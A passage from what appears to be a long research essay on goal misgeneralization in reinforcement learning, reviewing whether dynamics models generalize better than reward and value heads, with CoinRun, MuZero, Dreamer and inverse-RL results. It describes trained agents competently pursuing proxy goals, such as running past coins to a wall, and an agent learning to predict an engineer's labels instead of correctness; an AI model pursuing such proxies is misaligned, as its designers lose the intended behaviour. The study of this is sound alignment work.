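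Most of the models that worked from camera images did much worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T. The success rate of LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and dynamics together, fell from 84.7% to 27.3%. DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder, fell from 74% to 11.3%. One model stayed at about 85%. It is trained in part to predict which action led from one internal state to the next, which encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the agent can control.

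#### Habits in place of effects

Nam and colleagues explain how a model could do well in training and still know little about actions. Suppose the expert always takes the action $\pi_E(s)$ in state $s$, and let $T(s,a)$ be the true next state after action $a$. Now consider a model that ignores the action it receives:

$$\hat T(s,a) = T(s, \pi_E(s))$$

The model predicts what would happen if the expert were in charge. Its error on the expert's own recordings is zero, so testing on them can't distinguish it from a model that has learned what actions do. It would be useless for planning because it would predict the same future for every candidate plan from a given state.

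To look for signs of this, they held a training state fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with others from a fixed set $A$, and measured how much the model's internal prediction $\phi$ moved:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert$$

For Push-T, the nine actions were staying put and moving in eight directions. The predictions varied less across these actions in regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as they did in the other three environments. Nam and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't prove a prediction is wrong. But the pattern is what one would expect if the model had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions.

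Expert recordings can leave the effects of actions ambiguous, much as CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the wall leave the goal ambiguous. This matters for the selection claim, which assumes that training determines beliefs better than goals.

#### Giving the models the true state

A model that works from images can fail because its encoder misreads an unusual scene, even if it has learned the dynamics well. To separate these possibilities, Nam and colleagues trained three more predictors that received the true positions and angles. These succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts on Avoid-T. The image-based models' collapse on that task therefore seems to come mainly from how they represent the scene, so the paper's most striking example isn't a clean case of failed dynamics. LeWorldModel's short-range prediction error on Avoid-T was only 1.4 times its error on Push-T, which also shows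 that a planner can fail badly even when average error rises this little.

The true-state predictors maintained their planning success on all four tests in which the agent moves through free space. They did worse on tasks that required contact with an object, where prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude. In Stack-T, the agent has to turn the block the other way round and place it over the marked position. Prediction error was 70 to 476 times the error on Push-T, and success fell from around 90% to 54–71%. In Extract-Peg, a robot arm trained on recordings of pegs going into a slot has to pull one out, and success fell from over 70% to 17–25%.

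Those multiples depend heavily on each predictor's starting error. In a test with an unusual diagonal grip on a cube, two predictors' errors rose to about 1,000 times their original size, while the third's fell by almost half. But the third's error had started roughly 1,000 times larger than the others'. Among the free-space tests, Cube-Hop, in which the arm moves without handling the cube, was also an exception. Two predictors' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold, yet planning success improved.

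Even with these complications, the contact results are hard to reconcile with premise 1 as a general rule. The dynamics predictions failed even though the laws of motion were unchanged, the models received the relevant facts directly, and the goal was right. The experiment had no learned reward head, so it can't show whether one would have failed sooner or later than the dynamics predictions.

### MuZero's combined model

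Walker and colleagues used a variant of MuZero that also trains its dynamics model to predict internal states that match the encoding of what actually followed. Plain MuZero runs its dynamics model forward for a few steps and compares only the predicted rewards, values and policy at each step with real play, so the internal states can be anything that gets those predictions right.

There is a theory of why such a model might be good enough. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study models that may be wrong about the world but right about values. Take a set of policies $\Pi$, and let $V^\pi_{\text{model}}$ be the value that policy $\pi$ would have if the model were the real environment. The model is properly value equivalent if

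$$V^\pi_{\text{model}}(s) = V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \text{ in } \Pi$$

Suppose a game has clouds drifting across the background that never affect the score. A value-equivalent model can have them stand still or turn into other objects. If the equation holds for every deterministic policy (one that always picks the same action in a given state), then the best plan in the model is also the best in the real game. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards this condition.

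Plain MuZero's training encourages it to learn about things that affect reward and gives it little incentive to learn about anything else. On CoinRun levels with every coin at the wall, such a model could drop the coin from its imagined states and keep track of the wall. If someone then moved the coin, the reward head would fail partly because its input no longer contained a coin, so it would be arbitrary to call this a failure of the goal and not of the knowledge.

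Anand and colleagues found omissions of roughly this kind. They trained a separate decoder to turn plain MuZero's internal states into pictures, without letting the decoder influence what the agent learned. In Chaser, a maze game, the current internal state contained the character's precise position, but the state imagined five steps ahead did not. When the agent was also trained to redraw the screen, the imagined state still contained the position. The character's position affects the score in a maze game, so value-based training can miss even information relevant to the objective.

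How far plain MuZero falls short of the theory is the subject of a study by He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that actually followed with the rewards that the model predicted:

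$$\text{error} = \left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k \right|$$

They call this a value prediction error, although it doesn't involve the value head. It combines errors from the dynamics model and the predicted rewards, so a large error could mean that the model predicted the wrong future, or that it predicted the right future but the wrong reward.

The error was close to zero for one or two steps ahead. It grew steadily with the horizon, even for the agent's usual actions, and was larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control problems, a model from early in training was poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. These tests started from states the agent normally visits, so unfamiliar actions alone were enough to increase the error.

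The model's errors made planning worse. He et al. removed the value head and the learned policy's suggestions from the search, so that it relied only on the model's predictions. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. In the pole-balancing task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the task's true rules. Restoring the policy's suggestions helped partly because they kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. An agent's own policy can therefore hide faults in its dynamics model in normal use, and a tester who watches only ordinary behaviour might overestimate the model's knowledge. He et al. caution that their results may not extend to agents whose models are trained on other targets.

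### How often anyone has measured all the parts

None of these studies measured the errors of the dynamics model, the reward head and the value head separately under the same shift. Premise 1 requires that measurement, and without it the order in which the parts fail is mostly a guess.

| Study | What changed | Dynamics predictions | Reward-head predictions | Value-head predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
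| Walker and colleagues | Reward; in Meta-World also objects | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sasso and colleagues | Body and reward | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anand and colleagues | Levels in Procgen; tasks in Meta-World | Decoded pictures from two games | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tang and colleagues | Scene | Example frames | One trajectory | Not measured |
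| Nam and colleagues | Combinations of states and actions | Measured | No such part | No such part |
| He and colleagues | Action sequences | Measured only together with reward | Measured only together with dynamics | Not measured |

Most of the gaps reflect what researchers set out to study. Those who study transfer want an agent that does well on the new task, which they can judge from its final score. Those who study world models often supply the goal instead of having the agent learn a reward, because this makes the experiment cleaner.

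Studies more often separate the possible changes to an environment than the errors inside an agent. For instance, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid world in which one thing changes at a time: the obstacles start to move, the rewards take new values, the agent starts from a different side, or its view of the grid shifts by a cell. Without the reward change, the design would suit a test of premise 1 well, but its three agents have no dynamics models, and the outcome measured is how often they succeed.

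## Whether a reward head or a critic is the agent's goal

Premise 2 treats the reward and value heads as the agent's learned objective and the dynamics model as its world knowledge. If a reward head is just more world knowledge, an experiment in which it fails before the dynamics model compares two kinds of knowledge and provides no direct evidence about goals.

### The case for the premise

Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning partly because goals and capabilities are hard to tell apart elsewhere. For example, changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, and it is hard to say whether the classifier has malfunctioned or has competently used a real pattern that people don't see. A reinforcement learning task has separate functions for what happens next and what earns reward, so they could match capabilities to the first and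 goals to the second. Premise 2 is the further claim that the parts of a trained agent divide in the same way as the task.

Ngo and colleagues make that further claim for PlaNet, on one condition. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave PlaNet a dynamics model and a reward head but no policy or value network. It plans in much the same way as TD-MPC2, but scores a plan only by the sum of the predicted rewards over the planning horizon:

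$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h)$$

Predicted reward is therefore the only thing that makes PlaNet pick one plan over another.

Ngo and colleagues say that an agent plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. By this definition, PlaNet plans towards a goal if its reward head has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but they leave open whether it has. They would also include agents that score plans with a learned value function, as TD-MPC2 partly does.

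Their practical reason for separating the two parts is that a better dynamics model can worsen the agent's behaviour when the reward head is biased. In the coin game, an agent with a wall-favouring reward head and a poor dynamics model falls into pits and sometimes reaches the coin by accident. With a better dynamics model, it reaches the wall nearly every time, whereas correcting the reward head would change where it goes. Because the two repairs have such different effects, it seems natural to call the dynamics model knowledge and the reward head a goal.

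However, the requirement that representations be robust weakens the inference that knowledge generalizes better than goals. If the reward head's output turns to noise in new levels, the head did not represent outcomes robustly, so by this definition it never contained a goal that could fail to generalize. If it keeps favouring walls in every new level, it did contain a goal, and that goal generalized, although it was the wrong one.

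The definition also doesn't explicitly separate what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for value heads because a correct one gives a high value to standing one jump away from the coin, even though that position earns no reward. A high value is therefore not enough to show that an outcome is one of the agent's final goals.

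### A reward head as a prediction

The case against the premise begins with how a reward head learns. PlaNet's training adjusts the head to reduce the squared difference between the predicted reward and the recorded one:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_t - \hat r(s_t)\right)^2$$

This loss, averaged over many visits to a state, is lowest when the head outputs the average reward for that state, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid s]$. That average is a fact about the environment, like the spot where a jump lands. The loss does not favour high rewards over low ones, so training pushes the head's output toward 0 for a pit and toward 10 for a coin.

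The Dreamer 3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists the reward predictor as part of the world model, along with the dynamics predictor and a predictor of whether the episode will continue. One combined loss trains them all.

So a reward head's prediction is right or wrong wherever the reward rule covers the situation. In CoinRun's test levels, touching the bare wall earns 0. A head that predicts 10 is wrong in the same way as a dynamics model that predicts a successful jump over a gap the character falls into. (If someone added a silver coin to the game without deciding whether it counted, there would be no right answer yet.)

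Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Someone who believes a shop is open and finds it closed should change the belief, but someone who wants the shop to be open has made no mistake. By this standard the reward head is a belief, because training changes it whenever its output differs from the recorded reward. An agent can also believe that something is rewarded without wanting it, just as an employee can know what earns a bonus and not care about getting it.

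A defender of premise 2 can reply that how a part was trained doesn't determine its current function. PlaNet's planner picks actions for which the reward head predicts high reward. If someone reversed the sign of the head's output after training, PlaNet would start avoiding what it had been seeking at the next step. I think this reply is correct for PlaNet, whose reward head was trained to predict reward but works as a goal because the planner uses it to choose actions. But other agents use their reward heads differently, and reversing the sign would affect them much less.

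### What an error in a head does to behaviour

#### A planner that maximizes predicted reward

In a planner, an error in the reward head can change the next action, as it would for the agent whose head predicts a reward of 10 for the bare wall. But the reward head alone doesn't determine what the agent pursues. PlaNet has no value head, so running toward a coin beyond its planning horizon doesn't raise a plan's score, even if its reward head is perfect.

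The dynamics model can also send the agent to the wrong place. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies planners whose model of the world puts two policies in the wrong order. Let $F_P^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ under the transition function $P$, with later visits counting for less. The expected return of the policy is then

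$$J_P(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, F_P^\pi(s,a)$$

Let $P$ be the true transition function and $\hat P$ the learned one. The paper calls the pair exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi') > J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

An agent that compares these policies using $\hat P$ will prefer the worse one, even though it has the right rewards. The paper proves that some wrong reward function would produce the same reversal in an agent with the right transitions. One such function is

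$$r'(s,a) = F_P^{\pi'}(s,a) - F_P^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which rewards whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one.

In the coin game, suppose the reward head correctly gives 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else, but the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a coin halfway along will vanish before the character gets there and that another will be at the wall, as one always was in training. The planner will send the character to the wall. To an observer, this agent looks like one whose reward head gives reward for reaching the wall, although its only error is in the dynamics model.

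The proof matches the two kinds of error for only one pair of policies at a time, not for an agent's whole ranking, and some reward errors have no matching dynamics error. For example, if reward depends only on which button the player presses, a mistake about the reward can change which button seems best, but a mistake about the consequences can't. The reward head and the dynamics model therefore do differ, but behaviour that looks like a wrong goal can still come from the dynamics model.

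#### An actor trained on imagined rewards

Dreamer 3 uses its reward head to train its actor. For each action in an imagined trajectory, training raises or lowers the action's log probability in proportion to

$$\frac{V_t^{\lambda} - \hat V(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}$$

Here $V_t^\lambda$ is the blended target built from predicted rewards and later values, and $S$ measures how widely returns vary. If the critic estimated 8.5 for a state and the imagined trajectory comes out at 8.87, the action becomes a little more likely. (A further term encourages the actor to keep its actions varied.)

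If the reward head is wrong on imagined trajectories, the actor can therefore learn the wrong behaviour. Hafner and colleagues noticed a mild version of this early in training, when the randomly initialized reward head and critic could predict large rewards and delay learning. They fixed it by initializing the final-layer weights of both to zero.

Dreamer 3 chooses its actions with the actor alone, so reversing the sign of the reward head's output after training would not change the agent's behavior. But premise 1 compares the parts after training, in unfamiliar levels. There, the reward head could output nonsense while the actor collects every coin, or it could correctly predict a reward of 10 for a coin the actor runs past.

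The reward head and the actor will often fail together, because both take the internal state as input. If the encoder represents a scene incorrectly, both can produce wrong outputs. In that case the encoder's failure explains the behaviour, and the reward head's failure is a side effect.

#### A model-free actor with a critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method with no dynamics model and no reward head. The environment supplies the real rewards during training. The critic provides an estimate of how well things should go, so that training can tell whether an action did better or worse than that. In its simplest form, the comparison for one step is

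$$\hat A = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

A positive $\hat A$ makes the action more likely. If the critic overestimates every state by the same amount $c$, $\hat A$ changes by only $-(1-\gamma)c$, which is a thousandth of $c$ at the study's $\gamma$ of 0.999. Overestimating a single state does more harm, because it makes actions that lead into that state look too good and actions that lead out of it look too bad.

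A critic can also influence which experience the agent collects, by biasing the actor's updates. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with a separate network tends to bias these updates in a direction that makes the critic's own learning easier.

All of these effects occur during training. Someone could delete the critic afterwards, and the agent would play exactly as before.

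### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained agent is trying to get. He was writing about model-free methods such as PPO, in which reward affects the agent through training updates that strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action.

Suppose a developer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening the computations that were active just before it. Those computations were probably processing the trash, the bin and the movement of the robot's arm. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because its earlier successes didn't come from seeking button presses.

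One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things as much as getting reward. Some theorems also show that certain algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner replies that their conditions don't hold for realistic agents, which can't try everything. An agent that has never encountered a coin halfway along a level is a small example of this limitation.

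If Turner is right, even a perfect reward head would only predict the signal that shaped the actor, and the actor might be pursuing something else. He makes an exception for agents whose choices come mostly from an explicit search for high reward, a group that seems to include PlaNet. He doesn't extend the exception to AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose search depends heavily on a trained network's evaluations. He now thinks systems that know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, as language models do, are more likely to end up seeking reward than he believed in 2022.

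According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question in an online discussion of the dispute, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One argument for this view is that an agent's value estimates come from reward, and that further learning and search correct any that have drifted from it. This argument has some force for an agent that keeps learning, but nothing corrects a critic that assigns high value to walls once the network is frozen.

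### The critic as a set of desires

Steven Byrnes gives critics a much larger role in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He describes "brain-like AGI", a model-based actor-critic agent that nobody has built yet, and he thinks human brains work in a similar way. In his account, two learning algorithms run side by side. One learns about the world from sensory input and finds good plans given the agent's current desires. The other updates those desires, which the value function contains, to fit the rewards the agent receives.

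Byrnes illustrates the difference with everyday examples. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gives a person a new belief but no new desire, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a desire to do it again.

In this design the critic evaluates plans while the agent is thinking, so an error in the critic changes behaviour directly, as it can in TD-MPC2. Some alignment proposals depend on this. In 2023 Byrnes suggested that developers could find a concept such as human flourishing inside the system and edit the critic so that the agent strongly desires it, though he has since become more pessimistic about the idea. The same edit to a PPO agent's critic after training would not change what the agent does.

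Byrnes's account also suggests that a critic and a reward head are different kinds of thing. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. His brain's reward function might reward smoking highly if he tried it, and a well-informed reward head would predict this, but he doesn't currently want to smoke. So for Byrnes the critic corresponds to desire, while Ngo and colleagues' main example uses the reward head. Premise 2 treats the two heads as one objective, although they can favour different actions.

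Even on this view, the critic is still trained to predict future reward. Byrnes says its predictions become more accurate with learning, which he considers dangerous. If the reward function has flaws, a more accurate critic gives the agent more reason to exploit them, so the critic would become a worse goal as its predictions improved.

### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

In their CoinRun study, Langosco and colleagues directly tested whether an actor and its critic favour the same thing. They trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with every coin at the wall. The agents then generally ran past coins placed elsewhere. The actor and the critic were separate small networks on top of a shared image-processing network.

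The researchers then trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in some of the training levels. They counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization helped further. The same kind of agent mostly learned to go for the coin once it was away from the wall in a few training levels, so the original agents' failure doesn't show that this was too hard to learn.

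An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level in training missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. "Move right" is a good description of what the actor learned, but the coin seems to have had some influence too.

They averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They caution that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

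So far, the actor and the critic could have learned the same proxy, because moving right and reaching the end wall lead to the same place in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues tested whether they had by letting the character walk through the wall. If the actor favoured what the critic valued, the agent should stop at the wall or return to it after passing through.

The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. The actor kept moving right. The critic's lower values beyond the wall may be unreliable, since the agent had never been there in training, but the high value at the wall did not keep the actor there.

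The difference may come from the training levels. Touching the coin ended the episode, so the actor never had to learn where to stop, and moving right was usually a good choice. The critic had to predict the return, which rises as the coin gets closer and fewer dangers remain. It therefore needed some sign of how near the end was, and the wall is a good indicator of that.

This fits a more general point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The features that help an actor choose actions are related to those that help a critic predict returns, but they aren't the same. When the actor and critic share a network, training one can make the shared features worse for the other.

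Garcin and colleagues measured the difference in PPO agents on Procgen games. They compared actors and critics that had separate networks with ones that shared a network, using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The figures give the change relative to the shared network:

| What the internal features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
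| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

They explain the pattern with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs information about whether that part is defective. A critic also has to predict the rewards from the parts still to come, so it needs more information about the rest of the line.

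Garcin and colleagues conclude that critics specialize in information about both value and dynamics. This complicates premise 2, which counts the critic as part of the objective and keeps knowledge of the dynamics separate. If a critic fails in a new level, the failure may partly reflect a loss of knowledge about how the level works.

Someone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall in all 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could also pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. An actor and a critic in the same agent can learn different proxies, so a critic's failure off distribution doesn't identify the agent's objective unless the agent uses the critic to choose its actions.

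## What counts as an error in a learned objective

According to Premise 1, the reward or value head fails off distribution before the dynamics model does. A dynamics model fails when the next state it predicts differs from the state that follows, which anyone can check. What counts as failure is less clear for a reward head, because the correct reward in a new situation depends on what the agent's designer wanted, and the training data may not determine that.

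### Two reward functions that fit the same data

Suppose again that every coin in the training levels is at the right-hand wall. One reward head has learned to predict 10 for touching a coin, and another has learned to predict 10 for reaching the end of the level:

| Situation | In the training data? | Coin function | End-of-level function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running across open ground | Yes | 0 | 0 |
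| Touching a coin at the wall | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Touching a coin halfway along | No | 10 | 0 |

Both functions have zero error on the training levels, and so do many others. If $c$ again marks touching a coin with a 1, and $w$ marks reaching the wall, then

$$\hat r = 10\left(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) w\right)$$

gives the right reward in every training state, whatever number $\lambda$ is. For the coin halfway along it predicts $10\lambda$, which could be anything. Which function a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

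CoinRun does have a right answer, because the game's program gives a reward of 10 for a coin wherever it is. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues has no right answer. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designer wanted yellow things, the same agent generalized correctly. By contrast, whether the character can walk through the gem doesn't depend on what anyone wanted.

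A tester could compare the reward head's prediction for the gem with the reward program's output. But a program written for yellow lines will return some number for a gem even if its author never thought about gems. *Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, the formal score they use. A reward head can match the design objective in a new state and still be wrong by the ideal one.

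Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build a similar difference into their model of a designer. The designer can be uncertain about the transition function because they don't know how the world works, or because writing the function down precisely takes time and effort. They are uncertain about the reward function only because they haven't written it down yet. The model assumes that people could specify what they want, given enough time. This assumption may be too strong, since someone who has never considered yellow gems may have no preference about them to specify.

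The designer's preferences are facts about the world, so a reward prediction can be right or wrong about them. An agent could learn these preferences by asking the designer, but not by acting in the maze. Walking into the gem shows whether the gem is solid, but not whether the designer wanted the agent to go there.

### Dynamics are underdetermined too

Training data also don't fully determine the dynamics, such as what happens after the character touches a coin halfway through the level. One model might predict that the level ends and another that the character keeps running, and both would fit the training data. The models that Nam and colleagues trained on expert recordings had the same problem on a larger scale, because it was hard to tell the effects of actions from the expert's habits in those recordings.

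Training data leaves both rewards and next states ambiguous in states it doesn't cover. The two kinds of prediction differ in what makes them correct and in whether later experience reveals the correct answer. An agent that takes one step from a new state observes the correct next state, but it observes the correct reward only if the reward signal there matches what the designer wants.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a further asymmetry, which applies to extremely capable agents. It starts from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that any agent which finds the best policy under every possible shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics. That theorem takes the agent's goal as given, but the paper's own result is about the goal.

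One paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make exactly the same policies optimal throughout training. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, provided that the two goals call for very different behaviour outside training and that the training method might produce any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions.

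The proof doesn't show how likely this is. The theorem about dynamics also assumes an agent that is optimal under every shift, which no real agent is. An agent that is optimal only on its training levels can have false beliefs about other levels. The asymmetry therefore holds for agents whose competence already generalizes, and it can't show that competence will generalize.

Labels can be ambiguous even when the question is factual. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label is right, and the training code contains no bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The answers to "Is this code correct?" and "What would the engineer say?" therefore match throughout training, but they differ on harder code.

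### The same problem in reverse

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out its reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can fail even if the agent acts perfectly. Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because one set is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. They call this representational unidentifiability. (It also covers the fact that an agent with a constant reward could behave in any way at all, so an observer can never rule that reward out.)

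Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that also get a bonus for keeping their actions varied. They prove that an observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

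Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from the experimental kind of ambiguity. Running to the right-hand wall is optimal whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level, so an observer of the training levels couldn't tell which goal the agent was pursuing. An environment in which the two reward functions have different optimal behaviour would remove the ambiguity, both for the observer and in training.

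The distinction also matters when scoring a reward head. PlaNet adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps. If its reward head overestimated every state by 3, its squared error would be 9 everywhere, but every plan's score would rise by the same amount and the agent would act as before. A head that was wrong only about coins halfway along could have a tiny average error and still send the agent to the wrong place.

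### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

The main definitions of goal misgeneralization avoid this difficulty by judging behaviour instead of reward predictions. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under one, an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. Under the other, a device was following a fixed rule $d$ from observations to actions, without a goal. They average each explanation over many possibilities, with prior weights $\eta$:

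$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were to reach one square or another. The device could see only what kind of cell was in front of it. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path, so no trained agent was involved. In the results, a lower number in the middle columns means a more probable path:

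| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new start, until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

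The calculation classifies the path to the goal's old location as goal-directed, like the successful paths, and it differs from them only in its low reward. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* counts a model as capable of a task if the model can be tuned to do it well with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. It counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model goal-misgeneralizes if, in the test setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

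One of the paper's examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than random movement, even though it could observe its penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

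Both definitions include only agents that still act competently. They exclude agents that kept the right goal but lost their competence, so a long list of goal misgeneralization cases can't show that capabilities generalize better than goals. The comparison also requires counting the excluded cases, such as the contact tasks on which Nam and colleagues' planners failed despite having the right goal.

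### Objectives that extrapolate coherently

An agent whose training doesn't determine its goal might behave erratically in new situations, or it might pursue something consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which happens in agents without a dynamics model. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some then trained on a second object. The 12 possible first objects and 8 possible second ones gave 108 training histories. Another 190 included an irrelevant object as a distraction.

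They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. With 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to seek, there were 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

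Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Erratic choices wouldn't fit a single ranking nearly as well. However, the agents ignored most objects and often ended an episode without reaching either one, so the result shows that their preferences were consistent, not that they eagerly pursued every object.

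Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red things of other shapes, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things. Langosco and colleagues' agent had also chosen colour over shape. In each case the training reward didn't favour either feature, so the inductive bias of the network and its training method determined the preference, regardless of what anyone wanted.

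#### How earlier goals persist

The agent also kept its preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the current target's value to a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 1, all features start at 0, and training changes the target's two features equally. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to each of its features. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond still at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. If it had trained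 only on the red cross, cross would be at 0.5.

Their full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. Its average prediction error across all the agents was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that ignored the first stage of training and 0.368 for random guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history.

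These agents' objectives did generalize, in that they kept guiding behaviour consistently in situations unlike training. The designer might not want an agent that prefers blue diamonds to red crosses after training on red crosses, but the selection claim predicts this kind of failure, rather than a predictor that has merely become inaccurate.

### Finding the levels that settle the question

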